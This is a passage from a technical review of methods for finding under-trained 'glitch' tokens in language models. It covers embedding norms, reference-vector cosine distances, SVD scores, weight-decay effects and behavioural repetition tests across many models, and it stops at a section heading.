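In 2024, Land and Bartolo built a detector on two predictions about tokens absent from the training data. They predicted that such a token's untied input embedding ends up short, and that its output embedding points the same way as those of other unused tokens. Searches for hubs and clusters don't depend on predictions of this kind. Land and Bartolo's program first classifies the vocabulary using the tokenizer alone. It then ranks the tokens by a score computed from the model's weights and prompts the model with the most suspicious 2%.

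### Sorting the vocabulary

The program converts each token number to text and tokenizes that text again. If the result is not the original token, ordinary text can never produce that token, and the program labels it unreachable. Most unreachable tokens result from configuration errors or conflicts between learned tokens and ones developers added by hand. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens were unreachable, and their vectors showed clearly that they were untrained.

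This check fails for tokens that contain only part of a character. UTF-8 uses up to four bytes per character, and a token with only the first two bytes of a four-byte character does not correspond to any text. Land and Bartolo list these tokens separately and leave both groups out of the later steps because they are unsuitable for automatic prompts. Their counts of confirmed tokens therefore omit some of the most certain cases, including the 13 bytes that never appear in valid UTF-8.

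### Input length and the reference vector

For a model with untied embeddings, the indicator is the norm ‖eᵢ‖ of the token's input embedding eᵢ, and a smaller norm is stronger evidence of under-training. Computing this indicator doesn't require examples of unused tokens.

In a tied model, the output side moves every vector, so length is a poor guide. Land and Bartolo instead choose a set R of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders or matrix rows beyond the end of the vocabulary. They average the output embeddings of these tokens to get a reference vector:

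u_ref = (1/|R|) Σ uⱼ, summed over the tokens j in R

The indicator is each token's cosine distance from u_ref, the average of the unused tokens' vectors. For example, if two unused tokens have the vectors (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), the reference is (−3, 0). A token at (−1, 0.1) is much shorter but points almost the same way, so its distance is only 0.005. A token at (1, 1) has a distance of 1.71. Each unused vector combines the shared drift with its own random starting value. Averaging n of them makes the random part about √n times smaller than in a single vector and preserves the drift.

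Both indicators are available for untied models. Land and Bartolo rank by input length there and compute the output distances for comparison.

They also tested more complicated versions, because the embeddings in Google's Gemma models were all very similar to each other. A large component shared by the whole vocabulary makes all cosine distances small, which could hide the unused tokens. One correction subtracts the mean output embedding μ from every vector. The other removes the first principal component v, the direction of length 1 along which the vectors vary most:

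centred: uᵢ − μ

component removed: uᵢ − (v · uᵢ)v

They recomputed the reference vector and the cosine distances after each correction. They also tried the straight-line distance ‖uᵢ − u_ref‖, which centring does not change. The table shows how many of the top 2% of tokens under each indicator failed the behavioural test.

| Model | Cosine distance | Centred | Component removed | Straight-line distance | Input length |
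|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 306 | 302 | 301 | 309 | – |
| Command R+ | 75 | 79 | 74 | 83 | – |
| Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 3,310 | 2,889 | 3,052 | – |
| Gemma 7B | 800 | 802 | 797 | 800 | – |
| GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | – |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 63 | 54 | 63 | 60 | 53 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 177 | 178 | 177 | 179 | 175 |

Centring helped in Gemma 2B but hurt in Mistral, so Land and Bartolo kept the simple cosine distance. In Mistral, they found 63 faulty tokens with cosine distance and 53 with input embedding length. Input embedding length is convenient but not always the better choice for an untied model.

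### Checking the candidates with prompts

The behavioural test uses three prompts. The first shows a device repeating its input many times and stops just before the next repetition. The second asks an assistant what the token means, after an example in which the reply begins by quoting the phrase. The third repeats the token over and over. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and the program records the candidate token's highest probability at any of these positions. The test confirms the candidate as under-trained if that probability is below 1%.

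The prompts vary in their spacing and quotation marks, because a model may otherwise write a nearly identical token, such as the same word without its leading space. The threshold is strict, so a token that reaches a probability of 5% is not confirmed as under-trained, even though the model would rarely write it when asked. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that unconfirmed tokens can still cause errors.

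### The test against OLMo's training data

Land and Bartolo plotted their indicators for OLMo v1.7, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, against the number of times each token occurred in the first pass through that data. The Allen Institute for AI supplied the counts. All the indicators rose with frequency across about ten orders of magnitude, so they also separated rare tokens from common ones. The input embeddings of untrained tokens had lengths near zero.

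They also ran the behavioural test on all 49,575 suitable tokens, which shows how many faulty tokens the 2% cutoff misses. Of the 191 tokens that failed, 175 were among the 993 with the shortest input embeddings. Recall is therefore 92% and precision 18%, and a token within the cutoff is about 46 times as likely to fail as one chosen at random. Precision is low mostly because the cutoff selects far more tokens than are faulty, and even a perfect ranking would reach only 19%. Every token at the most suspicious end of the ranking failed, compared with 16 of the tokens outside the cutoff, about one in 3,000.

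Land and Bartolo's overview of all models gives 178 confirmed tokens for OLMo instead of 175. The 178 figure matches the result for the centred cosine distance, and using it instead of 175 changes recall by less than two percentage points.

These percentages measure how well the length of a token's input embedding vector predicts bad behaviour. The evidence on training exposure comes from the plots. Testing of the whole vocabulary is reported only for OLMo v1.7, so recall in the other models is unknown.

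### Why models differ so much

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, but the numbers ranged widely.

| Model | Embeddings | Tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 52B | Untied | 1,280 | 6 | 0.5% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Untied | 993 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Pythia 6.7B | Untied | 993 | 14 | 1.4% |
| Command R+ 104B | Tied | 5,012 | 75 | 1.5% |
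| Command R 35B | Tied | 5,012 | 306 | 6.1% |
| GPT-2 XL 1.5B | Tied | 999 | 67 | 6.7% |
| StableLM2 12B | Untied | 1,997 | 138 | 6.9% |
| Gemma 7B | Tied | 5,117 | 800 | 15.6% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Untied | 993 | 178 | 17.9% |
| GPT-J 6B | Untied | 999 | 200 | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Untied | 2,540 | 556 | 21.9% |
| Gemma 2B | Tied | 5,117 | 3,161 | 61.8% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Untied | 2,966 | 2,450 | 82.6% |

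The number of under-trained tokens in a model is best explained by how closely the tokenizer's training data matches the model's. GPT-NeoX, Pythia and OLMo share a tokenizer built on the Pile, a large public text collection. GPT-NeoX and Pythia were also trained on the Pile, and they have 10 and 14 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo was trained on other data and has 178. Pythia and OLMo are about the same size, so model size cannot explain the difference between them.

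Qwen1.5 is at the other extreme, with 83% of the tested tokens failing. Its developers started from OpenAI's tokenizer of about 100,000 tokens and extended it to more than 150,000. The additions include archaic Chinese characters and Korean characters that do not occur in normal text. Because so many of the tested tokens failed, the 2% cutoff probably left out many other faulty tokens, and the true total may be much higher than 2,450.

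A borrowed tokenizer does not always have such a large effect. StableLM2 uses a slightly modified version of the same OpenAI tokenizer and has 138 confirmed tokens. The match between tokenizer and training data also cannot easily explain why Gemma 2B and Command R each have about four times as many confirmed tokens as the larger model in the same family. Larger models may learn to copy a token from fewer examples, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 has more confirmed tokens (32) than the 7-billion-parameter version (20).

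Land and Bartolo also used shared tokenizers to test models whose weights are private. They took suspicious tokens from open models that use OpenAI's tokenizer and prompted OpenAI's own models to reformat a list of strings without changing them. Every model older than GPT-4o failed on many of the tokens. They also searched the published tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for long tokens contained in even longer ones. Some of these caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

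### Conditions for a useful signal

Input embedding length clearly separates tokens absent from the training data only if weight decay shrinks their vectors or if those vectors started much shorter than trained ones. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output embeddings. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply decay only to the weights that a batch uses, so the vectors of absent tokens stay short but clearly nonzero. Land and Bartolo still found length to be a good predictor in these models. Even within the Pythia family, results differed. Quemy counted 238 input embeddings shorter than 1% of the median length in the model with 160 million parameters, but none in the versions with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

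In tied models, the main difficulty is finding reference tokens, because a person has to choose them and a token that looks unused may have appeared in training. Markers for masked words, for example, often turned out to have been in the training data. Land and Bartolo suggest this is because code repositories and guides to language models mention them as ordinary text. Bytes that can't occur in valid UTF-8 and embedding rows beyond the end of the vocabulary are safer references.

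A bias in the final layer can also affect the output embeddings. GPT-J and Phi-2 add a separate bias to each token's score, so training could make an absent token unlikely by lowering its bias, without moving its vector as far. Land and Bartolo avoid this problem by using these models' input embeddings instead.

For control tokens that appear only in inputs, the length of the input vector is a better guide to exposure than the output distance or the behavioural test. One example is Jamba's start-of-text marker, the only trained token among the model's more than 1,500 special tokens. Jamba often gives its predicted token a probability close to one. This may be an effect of its hybrid architecture, and it may help explain why so few of its tokens met the 1% threshold.

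All the models in the study use byte-pair encoding. Tokenizers built by other methods may not leave the same unused fragments, so the typical rates of 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary may not apply to them.

### Dummy tokens as a built-in reference

Developers who train their own model can add dummy tokens that never occur in the training data, so they don't have to guess which tokens are unused. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) did this to compare two tokenizers for Indian languages, each with about 200,000 tokens. The first 180,000 were the same in both. One tokenizer filled the rest with more word fragments, and the other with frequent phrases such as "in the morning".

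Rana and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with tied embeddings on each tokenizer and averaged the dummy tokens' embeddings to get a reference vector. They then counted how many of the K tokens closest to it by cosine distance, with K from 10 to 400, came from the last 20,000 places in the vocabulary. The count was much lower when those places held phrases, and they concluded that the phrase tokenizer produces fewer glitch tokens.

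The dummy tokens are a reliable reference, but the comparison alone does not support that conclusion. A list of the K nearest tokens always has K entries, however well trained the vocabulary is, so if fewer are phrases, more must come from the shared part. The result therefore shows where the most suspicious tokens are in each vocabulary, but not how many are under-trained. Rana and colleagues also did not check the suspected tokens against the models' behaviour.

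### Near-zero vectors in 291 repositories

The largest survey of short input embeddings came from research on failures in further training. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched 291 public model repositories for input embeddings shorter than 10⁻⁶. They used Land and Bartolo's tokenizer check to exclude tokens that text cannot produce, and also tried each token inside eight short phrases.

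Such tokens appeared in 67 of the 190 untied models (35%) and in none of the 101 tied models. This supports using different indicators for tied and untied models. Many of the tokens were ordinary strings, such as Telugu word fragments in Nvidia's Nemotron models and Mongolian words in Falcon-H1.

Liu and colleagues confirmed in a controlled experiment that weight decay can shrink the embeddings of unused tokens. They trained four small models with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, 500 of which never appeared in the training text. In the untied model with weight decay, the input embeddings of all 500 unused tokens shrank to about 41% of their starting length, as the decay formula predicts. These embeddings did not shrink in models with tied embeddings or without decay on the embeddings.

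The researchers also examined OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. In this model, 251 tokens have near-zero input embeddings, and none of them occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. Every token that did occur had an input embedding with a length between 0.11 and 0.60.

The sample was small compared with the 5.13 trillion tokens of training. If it were random, a token that occurred 10,000 times in training would have about an even chance of not appearing in it. The vector lengths are better evidence, because 250 of the 251 are between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², close to what uninterrupted decay would leave. An occurrence late in training would have made a vector far longer. The remaining vector has a length of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ and may have received an update at some point.

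In a sample of 979 near-zero tokens from different models, 92% had output embeddings with more than 30% of the vocabulary's median length, so a search for short output embeddings would have missed most of them. A detector that uses output embeddings has to rely on direction or distance from a reference.

The newer practice of excluding embeddings from weight decay could remove the near-zero signal. The OLMo 2 developers did this to make training more stable, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for new models. Without weight decay, the embeddings of tokens absent from the training data keep their starting length, as in the first OLMo, so a model without near-zero input embeddings may still have many untrained tokens.

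### Tests on current models

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, tested the length of input vectors in four recent open models: Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B, MiniCPM5-2B and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. They compared these vectors with those of padding rows, or of reserved tokens in models without padding. In Qwen3.8-27B, the 243 padding rows have a median length of 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. The padding rows form a clearly separate group, although a search for lengths below 10⁻⁶ would find none of them.

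Zhang and colleagues examined the 128 byte values that UTF-8 uses only within longer characters or not at all. In all four models, the 13 bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8 had input embeddings less than half as long as the median for ordinary tokens. The other 115 all had the lengths of trained tokens. Some of these 115 never occurred in the 540 megabytes of public text that the team used to estimate frequencies, so embedding length indicated training exposure better than the sample did.

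This separation is perfect, but the cases are easy to tell apart. The researchers estimate that a typical valid byte in this group occurs tens of millions of times per trillion training tokens. The test does not show whether length can distinguish a token that never occurred from one that occurred fifty times.

To find out whether length can also estimate frequency, they compared the lengths of ordinary tokens' input embeddings with the tokens' estimated frequencies. The true frequencies are not public, so they combined counts from 40 kinds of text in assumed proportions. In Qwen3.8-27B, the rank correlation between length and estimated frequency was 0.68. The median length rose from 0.78 for the rarest tokens to 1.11 for those that occur about once in every 6,000 tokens, then fell slightly for the most common ones. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has the same vocabulary, the decline began at a frequency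 about 30 times lower, so the turning point depends on more than the tokenizer.

Beyond that point, a given length can correspond to two very different frequencies. When Zhang and colleagues used length to estimate how often the valid bytes had occurred, the median estimate was within a factor of four of the text-based figure for Qwen3.8-27B and within about 12% for MiniMax. For Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B, it was 50 to 60 times too low, so the steady relation in OLMo v1.7 does not hold for every model.

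Quemy found similar variation in 13 models by comparing the length of input vectors with token counts from English Wikipedia. The rank correlation was positive in nine, including Kimi K3 (0.50) and GLM-4.7 (0.15). It was 0.39 in Qwen3.8-27B, well below Zhang and colleagues' figure for the same model. Only a quarter of that model's vocabulary occurs in the Wikipedia text, so the choice of text probably explains part of the difference.

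None of the three tied models had a positive correlation. It was −0.46 in GPT-2 and close to zero in Qwen2.5-0.5B and in Gemma-4, whose vectors all have the same length by design. This is another reason not to rank tied embeddings by length.

A detector can still work when the correlation across the whole vocabulary is weak, because it only needs the absent tokens to be at one end of the ranking. GLM-4.7 has a low correlation, but its 128 input embeddings of length exactly zero are easy to find. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a more serious exception. Its embeddings are untied, but the correlation is −0.29, and Quemy reports that its shortest vectors belong to frequent tokens. Land and Bartolo recommend searching for the shortest input embeddings in untied models, but in this model that search would start with well-trained tokens.

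## What else can make a vector short, long or central?

In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, tokens that the model has barely learned can have input embeddings about as long as those of common words. In September 2025, an analyst measured the embedding norms of its roughly 201,000 tokens and found that about 936 form a separate group with norms near 2. Most of these are reserved entries, and the group also includes the bytes F5 to FF, which never occur in valid UTF-8. These short embeddings are consistent with Land and Bartolo's method. But the vocabulary also contains hundreds of phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, and some of these have norms above 200. One that means roughly "daily good lottery" has a norm of 206.6, compared with 246.7 for " accordingly" and 233.2 for "The".

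### Long vectors for unfamiliar tokens

The analyst tested whether OpenAI's models could read the phrases. GPT-5 and gpt-oss share a tokenizer, so both receive each phrase as a single token. The analyst took about 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked three sizes of GPT-5 and two of gpt-oss, four times each, to translate every token into English and name its language. Anthropic's Claude 4 served as a control and always answered correctly.

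Of the 49 tokens in the published results, the larger gpt-oss model got 10 right every time and more than half wrong every time. All five models got 11 tokens wrong in all 20 attempts. The tokens that the models translated easily, such as the name of a Chinese military-enthusiast website, also came from this list of long vectors. A high norm therefore did not show that a model could understand a token.

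The unrecognised tokens probably did occur in the training data, unless OpenAI copied their vectors from an earlier model. Because gpt-oss has untied embeddings, a token absent from training should have stayed in the short group, and these tokens did not. The analyst concluded that they had probably been absent, but they may instead have appeared in text from which the model could learn little about their meaning, such as lists of spam links.

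Tokens with more search hits on GitHub also tended to get more correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.448. Some GitHub repositories list such phrases to block spam. But a phrase with many hits there is probably common elsewhere too, so the correlation does not show where OpenAI got the text.

The Adam optimiser could explain how rare tokens get such long vectors. With common settings, Adam averages gradients over about 10 steps and their squares over about 1,000. If a token occurs once after a long absence, its vector keeps moving for several steps, and each entry shifts by a total of about 32 times the learning rate, almost regardless of gradient size. The vector of a token that occurs in every batch moves by at most about one learning rate per step in each entry, often back and forth. A few hundred isolated occurrences that push a vector in the same direction could therefore move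 it as far as many thousands of ordinary updates. OpenAI has not published its optimiser settings, so this is a conjecture.

### Does weight decay explain the short group?

The analyst attributed the norms near 2 to weight decay. Readers objected that developers often exempt embeddings from decay, in which case the reserved tokens may have kept their starting norms. With 2,880 entries per vector, a norm of 2 corresponds to random starting values with a standard deviation of about 0.037, which is plausible.

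The spread of the norms cannot show whether weight decay has shrunk the vectors, because decay multiplies them all by the same factor and leaves the relative spread unchanged. For random normal vectors with 2,880 entries, the lengths vary by only about 1.3% with or without decay. An early checkpoint would show whether they had shrunk. Another suggestion was that the unused vectors all started at some average value plus a little noise. This can be tested on the released weights, because such vectors would point in similar directions, while purely random ones would have cosine similarities near zero.

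The dispute matters little for finding the reserved tokens, because their vectors are far shorter than those of ordinary tokens either way. But the analyst's proposal to use vector length to estimate how long training lasted only works if decay made the vectors short.

### Frequency and the variety of contexts

Researchers had linked vector length to frequency and meaning in earlier word embeddings from small models such as skip-gram, which learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015) compared the names of the months, which occur in similar contexts. More frequent names had longer vectors, except for "may", which was much more frequent than the others but had the shortest vector because it is also an auxiliary verb. When a word occurs in different contexts, training moves its vector in different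 directions and the movements partly cancel. Very common words like "the" have short vectors for the same reason.

Months differ in more than frequency, so *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) separated frequency from meaning. It replaced occurrences of a real word with invented pseudowords that had different frequencies but the same distribution of neighbouring words. The frequency of "protestant" could be halved six times before the last pseudoword became too rare to use. For each word, vector length still varied approximately linearly with frequency. Some words tended to have longer vectors than others at every frequency, so context also affects length.

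Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, made the role of context precise. They compared the distribution of words near a word w, written p(·|w), with the distribution of words in the whole text, p(·):

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)], summed over all words w′

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the word's neighbours are a typical sample of the text, and grows as they become more distinctive. In a text of 17 million words, it was 0.04 for "the" and 11.31 for "rajonas", Lithuanian for "district".

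In skip-gram, the probability of a neighbour w′ depends on the exponential of the dot product between the vector of w and a second vector for w′. Small changes in the vector of w therefore change the predicted distribution in a predictable way. If ū is the average word vector, weighted by frequency, and G is the covariance matrix of the neighbours' vectors, then approximately

2 KL(w) ≈ (u_w − ū)ᵀ G (u_w − ū)

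The right-hand side is a squared distance from the weighted centroid, with some directions counting more than others. A word near that centroid appears in text with a typical mix of surrounding words. Among words with more than 1,000 occurrences, a linear fit between KL(w) and the plain squared norm explained 83% of the variation.

Rare words complicate this relation. A word that occurs ten times has too few neighbours to resemble the whole text, so it looks distinctive by chance. Oyama and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the text, which removes all real associations between words. KL(w) should then be close to zero, but it was still very large for rare words. Norms have a similar bias, so they compared each word's squared norm with low values among words of similar frequency. After this correction, a random proper noun had a higher value than a random verb 84% of the time, up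 from 66%.

Rare words in skip-gram can therefore have long vectors, and very common words can have short vectors close to the centre. This is the opposite of the pattern people expect when they search for under-trained tokens by looking for short, central vectors. GPT2-xl is similar to skip-gram in that common tokens such as " It" and " That" are among its most central.

The theory also applies to the hidden states of language models, because these models also produce probabilities through a softmax. A hidden state's distance from the centre should reflect how far the predicted next-token distribution is from a typical one. Oyama and colleagues tested four models and found that this relation held approximately in RoBERTa and Llama 2, but less clearly than in skip-gram. They did not test the vocabulary embeddings, whose lengths increase with token frequency in some current models and decrease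 in others.

Frequency alone does not explain the longest vectors in gpt-oss either. " accordingly" is far rarer than "The" but has a longer vector, and " settings", "Moreover", " logic" and " thereby" are also among the longest. The analyst suggested that late training on code and step-by-step reasoning had lengthened the vectors of words common in such text. If so, a vector's length depends partly on when in training the token was useful, as well as on how often it occurred.

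### Shared offsets and dominant directions

The offset that gathers many vocabularies into a narrow cone, an effect known as anisotropy, also changes the lengths of vectors. If each vector is the sum of the shared offset c and a part x specific to its token, its squared length is

‖c + x‖² = ‖c‖² + ‖x‖² + 2 c · x

Suppose the offset c has length 3 and each token's own part has length 2. The full vector has length 5 if the two parts point the same way, about 3.6 if they are at right angles, and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Tokens in all three cases may have had the same amount of training. The shortest vector is short only because its own part opposes the offset, and all three are equally far from the centroid.

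A few dominant directions can distort cosine distances in a similar way. Suppose two vectors both have the value 3 in one entry, and the rest of each vector has length 0.95 and is unrelated to the rest of the other. Their cosine similarity is about 0.91, and almost all of it comes from the shared entry. Subtracting the centroid helps if the large value is the same for every token. If it varies between tokens, the centred vectors still depend mainly on that entry.

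### Tokens added at the centroid on purpose

Developers often add tokens after pretraining, for example to mark the turns of a conversation or to cover a new language. Each new token needs starting vectors, and small random values can be a bad choice for the output vector because they give the token a score near zero. If the existing tokens usually have scores of −30 or lower, the new token receives almost all the probability before any further training.

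The researcher John Hewitt recommended in 2021 starting new tokens at the average of the existing embeddings instead. If μ is the average output embedding, the new token's score μ · h is the average of the existing scores. The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, so in a vocabulary of V tokens

exp(μ · h) ≤ (1/V) Σ exp(uⱼ · h)

The new token's probability is therefore at most 1/(V + 1), whatever the hidden state. By default, the resizing function in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use, now draws each new vector from a distribution around the average of the existing ones, with a very small spread.

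A token added in this way starts almost exactly at the centroid. It may also be a hub, according to the radius formula for central points. Its norm equals that of the centroid, which can be large, so a search for short vectors may miss it. Several tokens added at the same time start with nearly identical vectors and form a tight cluster.

A central position then shows that a token is new, but not that it works badly. Fine-tuning usually uses a low learning rate and few steps. At a rate of 0.00002, 100 steps of Adam move each entry by at most about 0.002, so a vector of 4,096 entries can move by about 0.13. A typical token in GPT-J is about 1.0 from the centroid. A turn marker could therefore appear in every fine-tuning example, work properly and still be among the most central tokens.

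Added tokens can also remain separate from the original vocabulary after much longer training. Rakuten extended Mistral 7B's vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens for Japanese and continued pretraining. When Land and Bartolo plotted their indicators for this model, the added tokens formed a distinct cluster. Only 66 of the 957 most suspicious tokens failed the behavioural test, so most of the roughly 16,000 added tokens were probably usable. The cluster could have come from how Rakuten initialised the added tokens, which the paper does not report, or from their later start or different training text.

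### What singular vectors measure

A further way to study the geometry is singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which a matrix's rows extend most. It writes the output matrix W, with one row wᵢ for each token, as

W = U S Vᵀ

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The singular values S₁, S₂, … show how strongly the rows extend along each of them, in decreasing order:

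Sₖ² = Σ (wᵢ · vₖ)², summed over all tokens i

The entry Uᵢₖ = (wᵢ · vₖ)/Sₖ is token i's score on direction k. For example, if three tokens have the rows (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), the leading direction is horizontal, with a singular value of √8, or about 2.8, and the vertical direction has a singular value of 1. For these rows, the tokens' frequencies in the training text don't affect the directions or singular values, because each token counts as one row.

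Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied SVD to the output matrices of gpt-oss-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and listed the highest-scoring tokens for each direction. Many lists were easy to interpret. One from gpt-oss contained software terms such as " Dependencies" and " Exceptions", and one from Gemma contained adverbs such as " inevitably" and " needlessly".

Miyashita also proposed a score for finding glitch tokens without prompting the model. It multiplies each of a token's scores by the singular value, ignores the signs and adds the results:

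score(i) = Σ Sₖ |Uᵢₖ| = Σ |wᵢ · vₖ|, summed over all directions k

In the second form of the formula, the score is the sum of the sizes of the row's coordinates along the singular directions, so it depends on the row's length and on how evenly the row is spread over those directions. In Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions, a row of length 1 scores 1 if it lies entirely along one direction, even the strongest, and 48 if it is spread evenly over all of them. A low score can therefore mean that a row is short or concentrated, whereas Miyashita describes it as a sign that the row points in directions with little weight. Untrained output embeddings may be short, or they may be concentrated because they consist mainly of the drift they share.

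Tokens more than two standard deviations below the average count as candidates.

| Model | Average score | Cutoff | Candidates | Lowest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 9.95 | 4.07 | 9,819 (4.9%) | Reserved entries |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.58 | 43.93 | 5,543 (2.2%) | Single ASCII characters, control characters |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.23 | 18.62 | 5,885 (3.9%) | Thai words, Arabic diacritics, reserved entries |

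The reserved entries and Gemma's single characters are good signs for the method. Land and Bartolo explain that Gemma's tokenizer has an entry for every byte, but text can never produce many of them because the same characters have their own tokens. The candidates in gpt-oss also include a Chinese token about plants that users already knew as a glitch token. But Miyashita has not compared the candidates with a labelled list, so the precision and recall are unknown. The Thai words in Qwen, which include those for "that" and "have", are very common in Thai. Tokenizing them again would show whether ordinary text can produce these entries.

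The singular values also limit how large a shared offset can be. The offset is the average of all the rows, and its length is at most S₁/√V, where V is now the number of tokens. The average length of a row is at least the average score divided by √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The offset's length is therefore at most 26% of the average row length in gpt-oss, 47% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 66% in Gemma-2-2B, so an offset could affect norms and cosine distances much more in Gemma than in gpt-oss.

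### Opposite signs for the same kind of token

The Chinese spam phrases have some of the longest input embeddings in gpt-oss, but in Miyashita's analysis of the output matrix, a dense group of lottery phrases scored about 0.87, close to the 0.63 of the reserved entries and far below the average of 9.95. No row of a matrix can be longer than the matrix's largest singular value, which is 21.76 for this output matrix, so the vectors with norms above 200 must come from a separate input matrix.

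A difference in weight decay could explain this contrast. Some training programs apply decay to the output matrix but not to the input embeddings. If a phrase appeared for only part of training, its input embedding would then stay long, while its output embedding would shrink whenever the phrase was absent. Alternatively, the phrases may have occurred mostly in text that the model received as input but was not trained to predict, as with Jamba's start-of-text marker. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and the two analyses may not have measured exactly the same phrases. Still, a detector based on input length would have missed these tokens, which were identified using the output score.

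### Old spellings in Gemma

Until about 1800, printers often used the long s (ſ), which looks like an f without the full crossbar. In Gemma-2-2B, words with this letter, such as " itſelf", " myſelf", " pleaſure" and " Monſieur", have the highest scores on the leading singular vector and on two others among the first six. Miyashita concludes that Google trained Gemma on a large amount of old printed text, which left a dominant trace in the output matrix.

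Land and Bartolo's results for the first Gemma models suggest the opposite. Many of the tokens they list as under-trained contain the long s. One is " müſſen", an old spelling of the German word for "must". Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) states that the newer models use the same tokenizer, so these tokens are in both vocabularies.

The presence of these words in the vocabulary shows that old text was common in the tokenizer's sample, but it may not have been common in the training data for Gemma-2-2B. Google DeepMind describes that data as 2 trillion tokens, mostly English, from sources including web documents, code and science articles. It does not mention scanned books, though its list may be incomplete.

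A high position on a leading singular vector is also weak evidence that a token is common, because each token contributes one row to the SVD however often it occurs in the training data. The fifth singular value, whose direction has some of the most uniform long-s words, is 61.4. About 3,800 rows of length 1 pointing the same way, or 1.5% of the vocabulary, would be enough to produce it. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens in the first Gemma 2B, so a group of that size is plausible.

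The similarity between the long-s words is more informative. The top words on the leading vector have an average cosine similarity of 0.89, even though " Jeſus", " houſe" and " pleaſure" have little in common except their spelling. The French adjectives that dominate another direction average only about 0.6. Shared drift among rarely trained tokens would make unrelated words this similar, but so might real training on old books, if the model learned little about each word except to predict it only in old text.

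The comparison between the two generations of Gemma is uncertain for other reasons too. Land and Bartolo's example is German, while most of Miyashita's are English. Google also trained the 2B model by distillation, so it learned to match a larger model's probabilities instead of only the correct next token. The gradient for an output embedding is then (pᵢ − qᵢ)h, where qᵢ is the larger model's probability for token i. This gradient reaches zero once pᵢ has fallen to qᵢ, so the embedding of a token absent from the text may drift less than it would in ordinary training.

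Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by checking where known unused tokens, such as Gemma's bytes F5 to FF and its reserved entries, fall on the same singular vectors. If these tokens have scores close to those of the long-s words and point in nearly the same direction, the words are probably under-trained. If they lie elsewhere, and the long-s words are closer to ordinary words of moderate frequency, Miyashita's reading becomes more likely. The comparison has to include both ends of each vector, because the signs in an SVD are arbitrary. Reversing the signs of vₖ and every Uᵢₖ gives an equally valid result, so the tokens with the highest scores in one run may have the lowest in another. On the leading vector, where most tokens may have the same sign, the highest-scoring tokens could be those that extend either furthest or least along the shared direction.

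## Does an unusual vector mean unusual behaviour?

An extremely unusual vector is a good sign of unusual behaviour. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first 1,000 tokens in Land and Bartolo's ranking all failed a repetition test by Wu and colleagues. An ordinary vector is a much weaker sign of normal behaviour, because many tokens with ordinary vectors also misbehave, though the number depends on the test.

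### One model, four counts

Four teams have asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to repeat its own tokens, and their counts of faulty tokens range from 20 to 6,425. Land and Bartolo count a token as faulty only if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt. Wu and colleagues count it only if some other token is more probable after each of three prompts. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) and *GlitchProber* each use a single prompt, but the one in *GlitchCleaner* also begins the model's answer.

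| Test | Tokens tested | Failures | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | The most suspicious 2% | 20 | 0.06% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2,000 chosen by their search | 532 | 1.7% |
| Fan and colleagues | 31,771 | 4,743 | 14.8% |
| *GlitchProber* | 32,000 | 6,425 | 20.1% |

The two strict tests covered only part of the vocabulary, so their totals are minimums. The other two covered nearly all of it, but their totals differ by 1,682 tokens. Fan and colleagues left out 229 entries, mostly ones that ordinary text cannot produce, so at least 1,453 tokens failed one prompt and passed the other, even though the model's vectors were the same in both cases.

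The gap is just as wide in newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wu and colleagues found 1,164 glitch tokens (0.9% of the vocabulary) in 2,000 checks. Tang and colleagues tested every token in the same model with one prompt each for repetition, spelling and length. They found that 11,733 tokens (9.1%) failed the repetition task and 22,026 (17.17%) failed at least one of the three. In Qwen3.8-27B, 29,451 tokens (11.86%) failed at least one. A search limited to the 2,000 shortest vectors in Llama could find at most 17% of the repetition failures.

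The scoring rules differ in what they check as well as in how strict they are. Wu and colleagues' main prompt stops just before the repeated string, and the model passes only if it produces the tested token next. A model that would write the same text in smaller tokens fails. Tang and colleagues compare the bytes of the finished answer, which allows smaller tokens but could count a missing leading space as an error.

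### Is a miscounted letter evidence of missing training?

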